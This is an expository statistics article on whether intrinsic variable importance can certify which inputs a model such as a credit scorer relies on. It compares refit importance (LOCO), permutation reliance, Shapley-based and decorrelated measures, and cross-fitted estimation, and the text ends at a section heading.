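# Intrinsic variable importance: can it certify which inputs an AI system relies on?

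## Three questions about what a model relies on

In statistics, variable importance is how much an input contributes to predicting an outcome. The many ways to measure it do not all measure the same thing. Intrinsic variable importance measures how much worse the best possible predictor would be without the input. Biostatisticians developed this measure between 2017 and 2021, along with a way to put a valid confidence interval around it using any machine-learning method for the estimation. Many popular measures of what a fitted model uses come without a confidence interval, as Zhao and Williamson (2026) point out in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*.

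A lender might use a credit model to predict whether an applicant will fail to repay. The model's inputs are the applicant's income, existing debts, repayment history and postcode, and someone asks whether it relies on postcode.

The worry behind the question is often race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose training data contain nothing about skin colour. The system still learns that people in one postcode tend to default, and if that postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin. Sharma (2026) writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from the lender Upstart, that surnames and occupations can carry the same information. Lenders typically remove an input once they flag it as a proxy (a stand-in for a protected attribute), and lose some accuracy by doing so.

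Courts also ask what a model relies on. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer had a right to learn which personal data were used in the assessment and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. Credit scoring will also count as a high-risk use of AI in the EU from December 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026).

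"Does the model rely on postcode?" can mean at least three things, and the lender would have to do different work to answer each.

The question can be about the applicants, namely whether postcode helps predict who will default when income, debts and repayment history are already known. This is **intrinsic importance**. It depends on who applies and on what else the lender records, so it can change even if the model stays the same. For example, if the lender starts recording each applicant's employer, and employer provides most of the same information as postcode, the intrinsic importance of postcode drops. A high value also doesn't mean that the lender's own model relies heavily on postcode, since the training may have missed the pattern. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, give this as their reason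 for wanting a measure that does not refer to any one algorithm.

The lender may instead want to know how much the model's error would change if it dropped postcode. To find out, it deletes the column, runs the same training procedure again and compares the errors of the two models. The difference is **refit importance**, which much of the literature calls leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for an input). This is the relevant measure for a lender about to remove a flagged input, but it does not measure the model now in use. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call it "algorithm reliance" and object that comparing two models does not measure how much either one relies on the input. The second model can make up for the missing postcode by using other data.

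A rejected applicant instead wants to know whether this model would have given a different answer for an address across town. To find out, the lender keeps the model's weights fixed, with no retraining, and changes only the input. The model's **reliance** on that input is how much the output or the loss then changes. The Court of Justice described something similar when it suggested that an explanation might include how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result.

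Fisher and colleagues measure reliance over a whole population. They randomly swap the values of one input between people, keep the other inputs fixed, and divide the model's average loss after the swap by its average loss before. A ratio of 1 means scrambling the input doesn't change the average loss, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubles. An auditor should also look at the outputs, because scrambling postcodes could move many scores, some towards the truth and some away from it, and barely change the average loss.

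Reliance is harder to measure when the model is secret. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting which offenders will reoffend, but could not run it on altered records. Instead, they took its published scores, considered a broad class of models that reproduced those scores fairly well, and calculated the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex within that class. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. That conclusion holds only if at least one of the models that reproduced the scores well relied on those inputs as much as COMPAS did, which nobody outside the company could check.

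A further question, which none of these measurements answers, is how the model gets from a postcode to a score. One network might amount to a lookup table of bad neighbourhoods. Another might contain something like an estimate of local house prices, which it combines with income. The two networks could match in loss both when the postcodes are intact and when they are scrambled. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine the internal computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this by trying to reverse-engineer trained networks.

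People easily confuse these questions, and the existing terms add to the confusion. Zhao and Williamson sort measures into intrinsic ones, about the population, and extrinsic ones, about a fitted model. They put both LOCO and the scrambling of inputs in the extrinsic group, although LOCO requires retraining and scrambling must be done without it. The same confusion appears in applied work. A 2026 study of weight gain, *Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score*, used the intrinsic measure and found an importance for age of about 0.06 in AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who gained the weight above a random person who did not. The caption describes this number as the change "when the model was run without the variable of interest", which a reader would take to mean refit importance, or even reliance.

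### The statistical terms

A *predictor* is any rule that turns inputs into a prediction. The lender's predictor turns four facts about an applicant into a probability of default. A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong one prediction was. Under squared-error loss, a predicted default probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the applicant repays and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if they default. Lower losses are better, whereas higher values are better for accuracy, AUC, and R-squared (the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for).

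The *population* is everyone a statement should cover or, more exactly, the probability distribution that new cases come from. The *sample* is the finite set of records the lender has. The theory treats those records as independent draws from the population. That assumption is questionable because a lender only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them, so its records describe past borrowers and omit the people it turned away.

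A flexible model can also more or less memorise the records it was fitted to, and so do very well on them. Analysts therefore divide the sample into *training data*, which they use to fit the model, and *held-out data*, which they use only to measure its loss.

The *conditional mean* is the average outcome among people who share the same inputs. Suppose that applicants with a certain income, debt level and repayment history default 4% of the time in one postcode and 10% of the time in another, and that equal numbers of them live in each. Their conditional mean is 0.04 or 0.10 if postcode is one of the inputs, and 0.07 for all of them if it isn't. Under squared-error loss, no predictor does better on average than the conditional mean, so it is the "best possible predictor" in the definition of intrinsic importance. For accuracy, the best rule is to predict default whenever the conditional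 mean is above one half. Nobody knows the true conditional mean for outcomes as complex as loan repayment, but many standard machine-learning methods are already designed to estimate it, as Williamson and colleagues note, so an analyst can use them off the shelf.

The lender has only a sample, so any importance it computes partly reflects chance. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Zhao and Williamson warn that estimates reported without intervals can make inputs look meaningfully different when the gap is mostly noise, especially when the sample is modest or correlated inputs share predictive information. Postcode and income are very likely correlated in this way.

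A *type I error* is a false alarm, such as concluding that postcode has some importance when its true importance is zero. A valid test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. That limit applies to each test separately, so a lender that tested 100 useless inputs could expect up to five false alarms. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

To *certify* a statement about intrinsic importance is to reach it by a procedure whose error rate follows from stated assumptions. For example, "the importance of postcode is above zero" is certified if it comes from a valid test at the 5% level. Such a statement may be wrong, and it concerns an average over the population. Engineers who verify software usually mean something stronger by "certify", a proof that a property holds for every input in some range.

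A result that holds on average may not hold for every individual. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) construct intervals for how much the prediction error for a new person grows when one covariate is missing. These intervals have the promised coverage across the population, but not in general at any particular set of input values. Similarly, a lender could hold a sound certificate that postcode adds almost nothing on average, even though postcode decides the case for a few applicants.

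### Where the approach comes from

The oldest version is the difference in R-squared between a linear regression fitted with an input and one fitted without it. This difference is easy to compute and explain, but it can mislead if, for example, default depends on postcode in a way that the linear model cannot express. In 1995 Doksum and Samarov proposed a nonparametric R-squared, which assumes no particular shape for the relationship, though they studied it with only one family of estimators.

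LOCO, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016, works with any training method. They train on half of the data, once with a given variable and once without it. On the other half, they measure how much leaving the variable out increases the absolute errors, and they compute an interval for the mean or median increase. One of their simulations had 200 observations and 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. The lasso, a form of linear regression that drops most variables, kept 17, including those five. The LOCO intervals for the five were well above zero, while the intervals for the other 12 were around zero.

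Strictly, such an interval describes the two models fitted on the first half of the data. Later writers also use "LOCO" for an idealised version that replaces the fitted models with the true conditional means. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) does this and calls the result a nonparametric version of R-squared, up to scaling. So "LOCO" can mean refit importance in one paper and intrinsic importance in another.

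Brian Williamson, Peter Gilbert, Noah Simon and Marco Carone, biostatisticians in Seattle, aimed at the idealised quantity from the start. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2017) sought a measure that would not depend on the estimation technique, would allow formal inference and would be meaningful to working scientists, in *Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques*. They kept the old difference between R-squared values but replaced the two linear regressions with the best possible predictors. Their method had trouble with inputs of exactly zero importance. The 2021 framework added a valid test for that case and extended the method to accuracy, AUC and other scores. Williamson and Feng adapted the approach to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among inputs, in *Efficient Nonparametric Statistical Inference on Population Feature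 Importance Using Shapley Values*. Other researchers have extended it to survival times and to differences in how people respond to treatment.

These statisticians tried their methods on house prices in Boston, heart disease in South African men, and an antibody against HIV. In the HIV study, they asked which features of the virus's proteins predict resistance to the antibody. The fitted models were tools for learning about the virus, and the statisticians could have replaced any of them with a better one. With a credit model or a large language model, the trained model itself is of interest because people will use it. It may fall short of the best possible predictor, and retraining it may cost too much. The proofs behind intrinsic importance concern the population, so whether they can certify which inputs one particular AI system relies on is a separate question.

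## Measuring an input by the accuracy lost without it

The definition of intrinsic importance depends only on the choice of a population, a score for predictors and a set of inputs to remove. It does not involve a trained model.

Write V(f, P) for the score of predictor f on population P, with higher values for better predictors. Statisticians call this the *predictiveness* of f. The oracle predictor f0 is the rule with the highest score among all rules that may use every input. Now take a group of inputs s, which could be postcode alone or postcode and surname together, and consider only the rules that ignore s. The best of those is the oracle predictor f0,-s. The intrinsic importance of s is the gap between the two scores:

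ψ = V(f0, P) − V(f0,-s, P)

The gap ψ cannot be negative, because the full collection of rules also includes those that ignore postcode, so its best rule does at least as well as f0,-s. An estimate of ψ can still fall below zero, because a model trained with a useless extra column can do slightly worse on held-out data than one trained without it.

The definition does not depend on a particular algorithm because the search covers practically all functions of the inputs, subject only to technical conditions. If it covered only linear functions, ψ would be the traditional difference in R-squared between two linear regressions. Without that restriction, one analyst using random forests and another using neural networks are estimating the same number. If their estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of them has estimated an oracle predictor badly.

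### Four ways to score a predictor

Williamson and colleagues give four examples of V. In the formulas below, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. E is an average over the population, and π is the overall share of people who default. R-squared also works for continuous outcomes.

The last column shows the calculation of postcode's importance for the earlier applicants who differ only in postcode. Half of them have a default rate of 4% and half have a rate of 10%. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that they are the whole population.

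| Score | V(f, P) | Oracle predictor | Importance of postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 1 − E[(Y − f(X))²] / Var(Y) | The conditional mean | 0.014 |
| Deviance | 1 − E[Y log f(X) + (1 − Y) log(1 − f(X))] / [π log π + (1 − π) log(1 − π)] | The conditional mean | 0.028 |
| Accuracy | P(Y = f(X)) | 1 if the conditional mean is above one half, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| AUC | P(f(Xa) < f(Xb)), where a is a random person who repaid and b a random person who defaulted | The conditional mean | 0.115 |

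Deviance is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome, measured in logarithms, that the inputs remove. Any predictor that ranks people in the same order as the conditional mean has the same AUC. The AUC calculation here counts a tie as half a success.

Postcode's importance is correctly zero when measured by accuracy, because the most accurate rule with or without it is to predict that everyone repays, which is right 93% of the time. AUC depends on ranking, and the lender can't rank these applicants without postcode, so AUC is 0.5 without it and about 0.615 with it. In the same population, postcode therefore has no importance for accuracy but some for AUC, so a certificate is ambiguous unless it specifies which score was used.

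Comparisons between inputs depend on the score too. In one of Williamson and colleagues' simulated populations, the stronger input was 1.7 times as important as the weaker one when measured by accuracy (0.236 against 0.136) and 2.1 times as important when measured by AUC (0.221 against 0.105). In their HIV study, mostly the same groups of features ranked highest under both scores, but the importance values differed greatly.

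Each of the four oracles is either the conditional mean or a simple transformation of it, so an analyst who can estimate conditional means can estimate all four versions of ψ.

### What the squared-error version measures

For squared error, ψ has two other forms that are easier to picture. Multiplying the R-squared importance by Var(Y) removes the scaling and leaves a difference between two average losses. To simplify that difference, split the error of the reduced oracle into two parts:

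Y − f0,-s = (Y − f0) + (f0 − f0,-s)

Now square both sides and average. The cross term, 2E[(Y − f0)(f0 − f0,-s)], is zero. Among people with identical inputs, the errors Y − f0 average out to zero because f0 is their mean outcome, while f0 − f0,-s is the same number for all of them. What remains is

E[(Y − f0,-s)²] − E[(Y − f0)²] = E[(f0 − f0,-s)²]

So the unscaled importance is the average squared distance between two predictions for the same person, one made with s and one without.

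The other form follows because f0,-s is itself an average. It is the mean outcome among people who share every input outside s, and that equals the mean of f0 among those people. The average squared distance of f0 from its own mean within such a set of people is a variance, which gives

E[(f0 − f0,-s)²] = E[Var(f0(X) | X-s)]

In words, this is the variance of the best prediction among people who are alike in everything except s, averaged over the population. For the loan applicants, the best predictions are 0.04 and 0.10, which have a mean of 0.07 and a variance of 0.0009. The variance of the outcome is 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.0651 gives the 0.014 in the table.

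*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) points out that this variance is already known as the upper Sobol' index in the study of how a simulation's output depends on uncertain inputs. Suppose the lender scrambles the postcodes by giving each applicant a new one, drawn at random from those of applicants with the same income, debts and history, and runs f0 on the altered records. The squared-error loss then rises by exactly twice the unscaled importance, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* proves with elementary probability. This holds for the oracle predictor under squared error. Under other losses the two quantities can differ.

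Zero importance under squared error means only that s does not change the average outcome once the other inputs are known. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) describe an input that changes the spread of the outcome but not its mean. The best squared-error predictor does not need that input, but someone estimating the risk of an extreme outcome would. This problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no outcome like default, because the mean determines the whole distribution.

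### When two inputs carry the same information

The definition behaves less comfortably when inputs overlap. Take

Y = X1 + X2 + noise

where X1, X2 and the noise all have variance 1, the inputs have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the noise is independent of both. The full oracle is X1 + X2, and its loss is the variance of the noise, 1. Without X1, the best available guess at X1 is ρX2, so the reduced oracle is (1 + ρ)X2. The two predictions differ by X1 − ρX2, which has variance 1 − ρ². That is the unscaled importance of X1.

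When the correlation is 0, dropping X1 raises the loss by 1. When it is 0.9, the loss rises by 0.19, and when the two inputs are exact copies, the loss doesn't change. The coefficient on X1 is 1 in all three cases. By symmetry, X2 has the same importance as X1, so exact copies both score zero even though together they account for 80% of the variance of Y. An analyst who deleted both inputs because each scored zero would lose all of that explained variance.

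The simplest protection is to remove the two inputs as a group. With neither available, the best prediction is a constant, and the loss rises by the variance of X1 + X2. This variance is 2 + 2ρ, which equals 2 at a correlation of 0, 3.8 at 0.9, and 4 for exact copies. Removing the pair reveals its importance because the reduced oracle can no longer use one input in place of the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the two individual importances add up to 0.38, a tenth of the importance of the pair.

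The separate importances of two inputs can also add up to more than their joint importance. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them comes up heads. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. Removing either flip lowers R-squared from 1 to 0, so each has an importance of 1, and so does the pair.

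Whether 0.19 is the wrong answer for X1 depends on the question. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor studying a disease with several biomarkers. She may ask which markers are associated with the disease, whether she has to measure a particular marker, or whether some other set of markers could replace it. They argue that each question needs a different score. Intrinsic importance is useful for deciding whether she can skip a test when she has the results of all the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that a zero for a duplicated input is "technically correct", but they expect users to conclude from it that the outcome doesn't depend on the input. They call the effect *correlation distortion*.

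Grouping is also limited because somebody has to choose the groups. Williamson and colleagues recommend using subject knowledge. Their HIV data had about 800 individual features of interest, and they scored 13 groups, such as the sites where the antibody binds. Without such knowledge, they suggest forming the groups with a clustering algorithm, but warn that nobody has yet worked out how to keep the intervals valid afterwards.

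Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one input, repeatedly adding the remaining input most correlated with the group, and plotting the group's importance at each step. The population value cannot fall as the group grows. A steep rise when the second input is added suggests that the first had a close substitute, although a second input that is important in its own right would produce the same rise.

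Another option is to score each input by how much accuracy it adds to a predictor with no inputs. In the worked example, X1 alone explains (1 + ρ)² units of variance, which is 1, 3.61 and 4 at the three correlations. The doctor can see from these scores which markers are associated with the disease, but they count shared information once for every input that carries it. With exact copies, the two inputs score 4 each, for a total of 8, although there are only 4 units of variance to explain.

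### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Williamson and Feng proposed a compromise between scoring an input alone and scoring it last. Imagine adding the inputs to a predictor one at a time in random order. Each input gets the average improvement at the moment it joins. With p inputs, and f0,S for the best predictor that uses only the inputs in S, the importance of input j is

ψj = Σ (1/p) × [1 / C(p − 1, |S|)] × [V(f0,S∪j, P) − V(f0,S, P)]

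The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(p − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The result is called SPVIM, for Shapley population variable importance measure. The better-known SHAP method applies similar averaging to the predictions of one fitted model, whereas SPVIM uses oracle predictors and describes the population.

In the worked example, X1 joins first half the time and explains (1 + ρ)². The other half, it joins second and adds 1 − ρ². Its score is the average, 1 + ρ, which is 1 at a correlation of 0, 1.9 at 0.9, and 2 for exact copies. X2 gets the same score, and the two scores always add up to the importance of the pair. Williamson and Feng wrote that measures with these properties "clearly address the issue of correlated features".

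Computing the scores exactly requires a separate oracle for every subset of the inputs, and 37 inputs have about 137 billion subsets. Williamson and Feng instead draw subsets at random and estimate all p scores with a weighted least-squares regression. They proved that with n observations, drawing a number of subsets proportional to n is enough. The estimate has one error from the limited data and another from the limited subsets, and drawing more subsets helps little once the second is about as small as the first.

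The sampling favours very small and very large subsets, so many draws repeat. For 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 inputs, the analysis required fitting models for only 119 distinct subsets, which took two hours. The rankings from boosted trees and neural networks agreed fairly well (a Kendall's tau of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the confidence intervals were wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman are more concerned about the amount of computation, since a large sample could still require thousands of refits.

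Their main objection, though, is that averaging over subsets doesn't solve the problem of correlation. They consider four cases of a linear model with d inputs, in which X1 has coefficient β, the other inputs each have coefficient γ, and every input has variance 1.

| Case | Coefficients | Inputs | Unscaled ψ of X1 | Shapley value of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only X1 has one (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
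| 2 | Only X1 has one (γ = 0) | Exact copies | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | All except X1 have one (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All except X1 have one (β = 0) | Exact copies | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

The Shapley value presents no problem in cases 1 and 3. In case 2 it is above zero, but with 100 copies it is only one hundredth of β², so a user could easily dismiss X1 along with every other copy. In case 4 the Shapley value of X1 is above zero even though X1 has no role in the formula for the outcome.

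The 2023 preprint mistakenly gives γ²d² for case 4. If all the inputs equal a single variable U, the outcome is (d − 1)γU plus noise, and the inputs explain γ²(d − 1)² of its variance. Shapley values add up to that total and are equal for exact copies, so each is γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten inputs and γ = 1, each value is 8.1. The printed formula gives 100, more than the 81 that all ten inputs explain together.

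Case 4 is also a weaker objection than it looks. When the inputs are exact copies, it is impossible to tell from the data which of them carries the coefficient. Case 2 with β = (d − 1)γ produces the same population as case 4, so any measure that depends only on the population has to give X1 the same score in both, as the corrected Shapley values do. Saying that X1 "has no role" in case 4 requires knowing something about how the data arose that cannot be learned from the population.

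The objection is stronger for inputs that are close but not identical. Suppose Y = X2 + noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2. The data now identify the inputs' roles, and X1 has a ψ of zero because it adds nothing once X2 is available. But its Shapley value is half of 0.9², about 0.41, against 0.59 for X2. The problem is milder in Williamson and Feng's own simulation, where one of the 200 inputs had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.7 with an input that did. Its true Shapley importance was about 0.04 in R-squared, compared with 0.19 for the other input.

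If the lender records both postcode and a measure of local house prices, and only house prices predict default directly, an auditor looking for proxies may still want to see postcode on the list. But the lender would be wrong to read 0.41 as the accuracy it would lose by deleting the postcode column, because it would lose none.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question the game-theory axioms that lead to Shapley values. Most subsets of the inputs make poor predictors, and it isn't clear why an input's behaviour in poor predictors should count towards its importance. It also isn't obvious that importances should add up when inputs interact. They ask, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" The value of ψ is easier to interpret because it is a loss of predictiveness.

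Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argued that fixing the mathematical problems introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. In one of their examples, adding an exact copy of an existing input changes the Shapley values but not the best prediction for anyone.

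Shapley averaging fixes one problem, that duplicate inputs all score zero, by adopting a rule for splitting the accuracy they share. The rule is reasonable, but it is a convention. Correlation still affects the score. In the worked example, it raises the Shapley score from 1 to 1.9 and lowers ψ from 1 to 0.19.

### Taking the correlation out

Verdinelli and Wasserman would prefer a score that ignores correlation between inputs, as a coefficient in a linear regression does. They offer two versions, both based on LOCO in its idealised form, which is the unscaled ψ. *Normalised LOCO* divides it by the part of the input that the other inputs cannot predict:

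E[(f0 − f0,-j)²] / E[(Xj − E[Xj | X-j])²]

In the worked example, the numerator and denominator are both 1 − ρ², so the score of X1 is 1 at any correlation short of perfect. If one input is an exact copy of another, the score becomes zero divided by zero. In any linear model, an input's score equals its squared coefficient. Computing the score for Xj takes only one extra regression, which predicts Xj from the other inputs, so it requires far less computation than Shapley values.

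The correction is exact only for linear models. If Y = X1² + noise, with the same two inputs as before, the normalised LOCO of X1 rises from 2 at a correlation of 0 to 3.62 at a correlation of 0.9, although X2 plays no part in the outcome. The score also depends on units. Recording income in thousands of euros instead of euros multiplies it by a million, so scores are comparable only if the inputs are on a common scale. A postcode has no average, so it would first need a numerical encoding. The normalised score also no longer measures the accuracy a lender would lose without the input.

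*Decorrelated LOCO*, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, introduced, goes further. It imagines a population in which the input of interest, W, is independent of the other inputs, Z, while the relationship between inputs and outcome stays as it is. The score is what LOCO would be there:

∫∫ (f0(w, z) − m(z))² p(w) p(z) dw dz, where m(z) = ∫ f0(w, z) p(w) dw

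The 2023 paper divides this by the variance of W, so the result equals the squared coefficient in a linear model. Unlike normalised LOCO, it also isn't distorted by correlation in nonlinear models.

However, the imagined population includes many cases that almost never occur in the real one. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.9, X1 and X2 differ by more than 1.34 in only about 0.3% of real cases, but in about 34% of cases once they are made independent. A third of the score then depends on predictions for combinations that the training data hardly contain. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, where one input was close to three times the square of another, the estimate of decorrelated LOCO was far too small for this reason.

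The standard statistical correction for such bias requires estimates of how densely the data fill the space of inputs. Those estimates are poorest when inputs are strongly correlated, which is when someone would want the correction. In the 2021 paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore use simpler models instead, such as one where W has a constant linear effect and the other inputs can have any effect. This gives a usable estimate by assuming that the same straight line continues into regions with little data to check it.

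When one input is an exact copy of another, decorrelated LOCO is undefined, and any confidence interval for it would be infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this more honest than reporting a zero or a small share. Correlation makes decorrelated LOCO harder to estimate, whereas it changes the true values of ψ and the Shapley value. They still call the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend normalised LOCO for general use.

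### Disentangling the inputs first

Wasserman has since tried another route with Jin-Hong Du and Kathryn Roeder. *Disentangled Feature Importance* keeps the shared signal and tries to trace which inputs express it. The method first transforms the inputs X into the same number of new variables Z that are independent of one another. It does this by optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. It then calculates the importance of each new variable, where correlation can no longer interfere. Finally it passes those importances back to the original inputs, in proportion to how strongly each input moves when a new variable moves:

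φl = Σj E[Var(η(Z) | Z-j) × (∂Sl/∂zj)²]

Here η(z) is the average outcome when Z = z, and Sl(z) is the average value of input l when Z = z.

The method needs no refitting for each removed input, and the paper derives confidence intervals under smoothness conditions. In a linear model with normally distributed inputs of variance 1, the scores add up to the variance that the inputs explain and match Genizi's 1993 breakdown of R-squared. With two such inputs, they also equal the Shapley values. In the worked example, X1 again scores 1 + ρ, and a bystander with a correlation of 0.9 again gets about 0.41. The bystander's nonzero score is intended, because the paper requires a score of zero only when an input is both irrelevant to the outcome and independent of the other inputs.

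The main drawback is that the score depends on the transformation. As the correlation in the worked example approaches 1, the score of X1 under ordinary optimal transport approaches 2. For exact copies, the paper uses a different transformation, with the shared variable as one new variable and pure noise as the other, and its formula then gives both copies the full 4. The paper presents its method as a family of measures, in which changing the transport cost, the target distribution or the amount of smoothing changes the quantity being estimated. Two auditors would have to agree on all of these for their scores to measure the same quantity.

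In another of the paper's examples, one input is U and the other is U² rescaled to variance 1. If U has a standard normal distribution and the outcome is U plus noise, the squared input is useless for predicting the average outcome, either alone or alongside U. Its ψ and its Shapley value are both zero. But the paper's formula gives U a score of 1 and the squared input a score of 2, even though the variance available to explain is only 1. The squared input scores higher because it changes steeply with U when U is far from zero.

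The paper warns that a large score is not evidence that an input is indispensable or should stay in the model. But a lender needs ψ for postcode, surname and occupation as a group to know how much predictive accuracy it could lose by removing all three.

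## Estimating importance with machine learning and cross-fitting

The importance of postcode, surname and occupation as a group depends on two oracle predictors, and the lender has neither. It can train two models in their place, one on all the inputs and one without those three, and compare their scores. Call the models f̂ and f̂-s, where a hat marks an estimate from data, and write P̂ for the sample. The estimated importance is

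ψ̂ = V(f̂, P̂) − V(f̂-s, P̂)

Statisticians call this a *plug-in* estimate, because the analyst replaces each unknown in the definition with an estimate. With flexible learners, plug-in estimates are often biased. A random forest, for example, smooths away some real detail to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting errors carry over into any formula that uses its predictions. As the sample grows, these errors usually shrink more slowly than the width of the confidence interval, so more data can make the interval less likely to contain the true value.

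The usual remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Williamson and colleagues noticed in earlier work that the R-squared version of ψ doesn't need this correction, and in their 2021 framework they proved the same for a large class of scores, including deviance, accuracy and AUC.

### Two formulas that react differently to error

Under squared error, the unscaled importance equals both the average squared gap between the two oracles' predictions and the difference between their losses. The two formulas give different results when trained models replace the oracles.

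For the applicants who default 4% of the time in one postcode and 10% in the other, the true importance of postcode is 0.0009. Suppose the full model pulls its predictions towards the middle, while the reduced model correctly predicts 0.07 for everyone.

| Full model's predictions | Error in each | Average squared gap | Difference in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
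| 0.045 and 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.000625 | 0.000875 |
| 0.05 and 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

An error of 0.01 in each prediction lowers the squared gap by more than half but the loss difference by only a ninth. Halving the error roughly halves the bias of the squared gap, from 0.0005 to 0.000275, and cuts the bias of the loss difference to a quarter, from 0.0001 to 0.000025.

The reason is an identity that holds for any two models:

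(Y − f̂-s)² − (Y − f̂)² = (f̂ − f̂-s)² + 2(Y − f̂)(f̂ − f̂-s)

The last term is a bias correction. It averages 0.0004 in the bottom row of the table, raising the squared gap to 0.0008. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) writes the estimator in this corrected form. Subtracting one held-out loss from the other already includes the correction, so an analyst who does this doesn't need to derive it.

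### Why the error enters only squared

The argument for other scores is similar. Let v0 = V(f0, P) be the score of the full oracle and v̂ = V(f̂, P̂) its estimate. Williamson and colleagues split the error into three parts:

v̂ − v0 = [V(f0, P̂) − V(f0, P)] + [V(f̂, P) − V(f0, P)] + r

The first part of the error comes from scoring the oracle on a sample instead of the whole population. When the measure is accuracy, it is the share of n independent people the oracle gets right minus the share it would get right in the population. Because the oracle is a fixed rule, this error shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/2) and follows a normal distribution in large samples, so an analyst can use it to build a confidence interval.

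The second part is the cost of using f̂ in place of f0. It looks like the dangerous one, since flexible learners generally approach the oracle more slowly than n^(-1/2). But f0 has the highest score of any rule, and near the top of a smooth hill the ground is almost level. A small step away from the summit loses height only in proportion to the square of the step. For R-squared this is exact:

V(f̂, P) − V(f0, P) = −E[(f̂ − f0)²] / Var(Y)

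The remainder r is how much the sample overstates the score of f̂, minus how much it overstates the score of f0. It can be large if the lender scores a model on its training data, because the model may have memorised that data.

The same split applies to the reduced model, and its error enters ψ̂ with the opposite sign. Zhao and Williamson give the exact result for squared error. On new data, the expected loss difference between two trained models is the true importance plus

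E[(f̂-s − f0,-s)²] − E[(f̂ − f0)²]

A poorly fitted full model makes the inputs look less important than they are, and a poorly fitted reduced model makes them look more important. The errors cancel if both models are equally far from their oracles, but the theoretical results don't depend on this.

### How close the models have to be

The main condition is that each model's typical error relative to its oracle shrinks faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the number of records. The bias from this error is about the error squared, so it shrinks faster than n^(-1/2), the rate of the sampling error, and eventually becomes negligible beside the width of the interval. With 10,000 records, n^(-1/4) is 0.1 and n^(-1/2) is 0.01. A model with a typical error of 0.1 would then add a bias of about 0.01, as large as the sampling error.

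This requirement is far weaker than what a naive plug-in estimate would need, but it isn't trivial. A correctly specified linear regression easily meets it, converging at n^(-1/2). If an analyst knows only that a function of d inputs has β derivatives, the best rate any method can guarantee is n^(-β/(2β + d)). This beats n^(-1/4) only if β is more than half of d, so two inputs require more than one derivative and 20 inputs require more than ten. In practice, learners do better when the function has a simpler structure, such as when only a few inputs matter. Williamson and colleagues likewise expect the rate to slow as inputs are added unless the learner can exploit such structure.

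Nobody can check the condition directly, because the held-out loss of f̂ is the oracle's loss plus the squared distance between f̂ and the oracle, and we can measure only the total. Trying several learners helps, since a lower held-out loss means a smaller distance, but the remaining distance is still unknown.

The theorem also has conditions that depend on the score. The score must change smoothly near its maximum, as R-squared always does. Deviance requires predictions to stay away from 0 and 1, where one confident mistake would incur an unlimited penalty. Accuracy requires that few people have a conditional mean very close to one half, since a tiny error in the model would flip their predictions. The loan applicants satisfy this easily, with risks of 4% and 10%. AUC requires that few pairs of people have nearly equal conditional means. The loan applicants violate this condition because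 half of all pairs are exactly tied, although the theorem's result may hold without it.

For accuracy and AUC, Williamson and colleagues measure the distance to the oracle by the largest error at any combination of inputs rather than the average error. This makes the n^(-1/4) condition much harder to satisfy, because a model that does well overall may still be far off for an unusual applicant.

Two more conditions are mild. The score must respond smoothly to small changes in the population, and each observation's contribution to the score must converge to what it would be under the oracle. The last condition applies to the version without cross-fitting and limits how complex the learner may be. Statisticians state it in terms of *Donsker classes*, which are collections of functions small enough that sample averages stay close to population averages for all of them at once. Flexible machine-learning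 methods often violate this condition.

### The influence function, and what "efficient" buys

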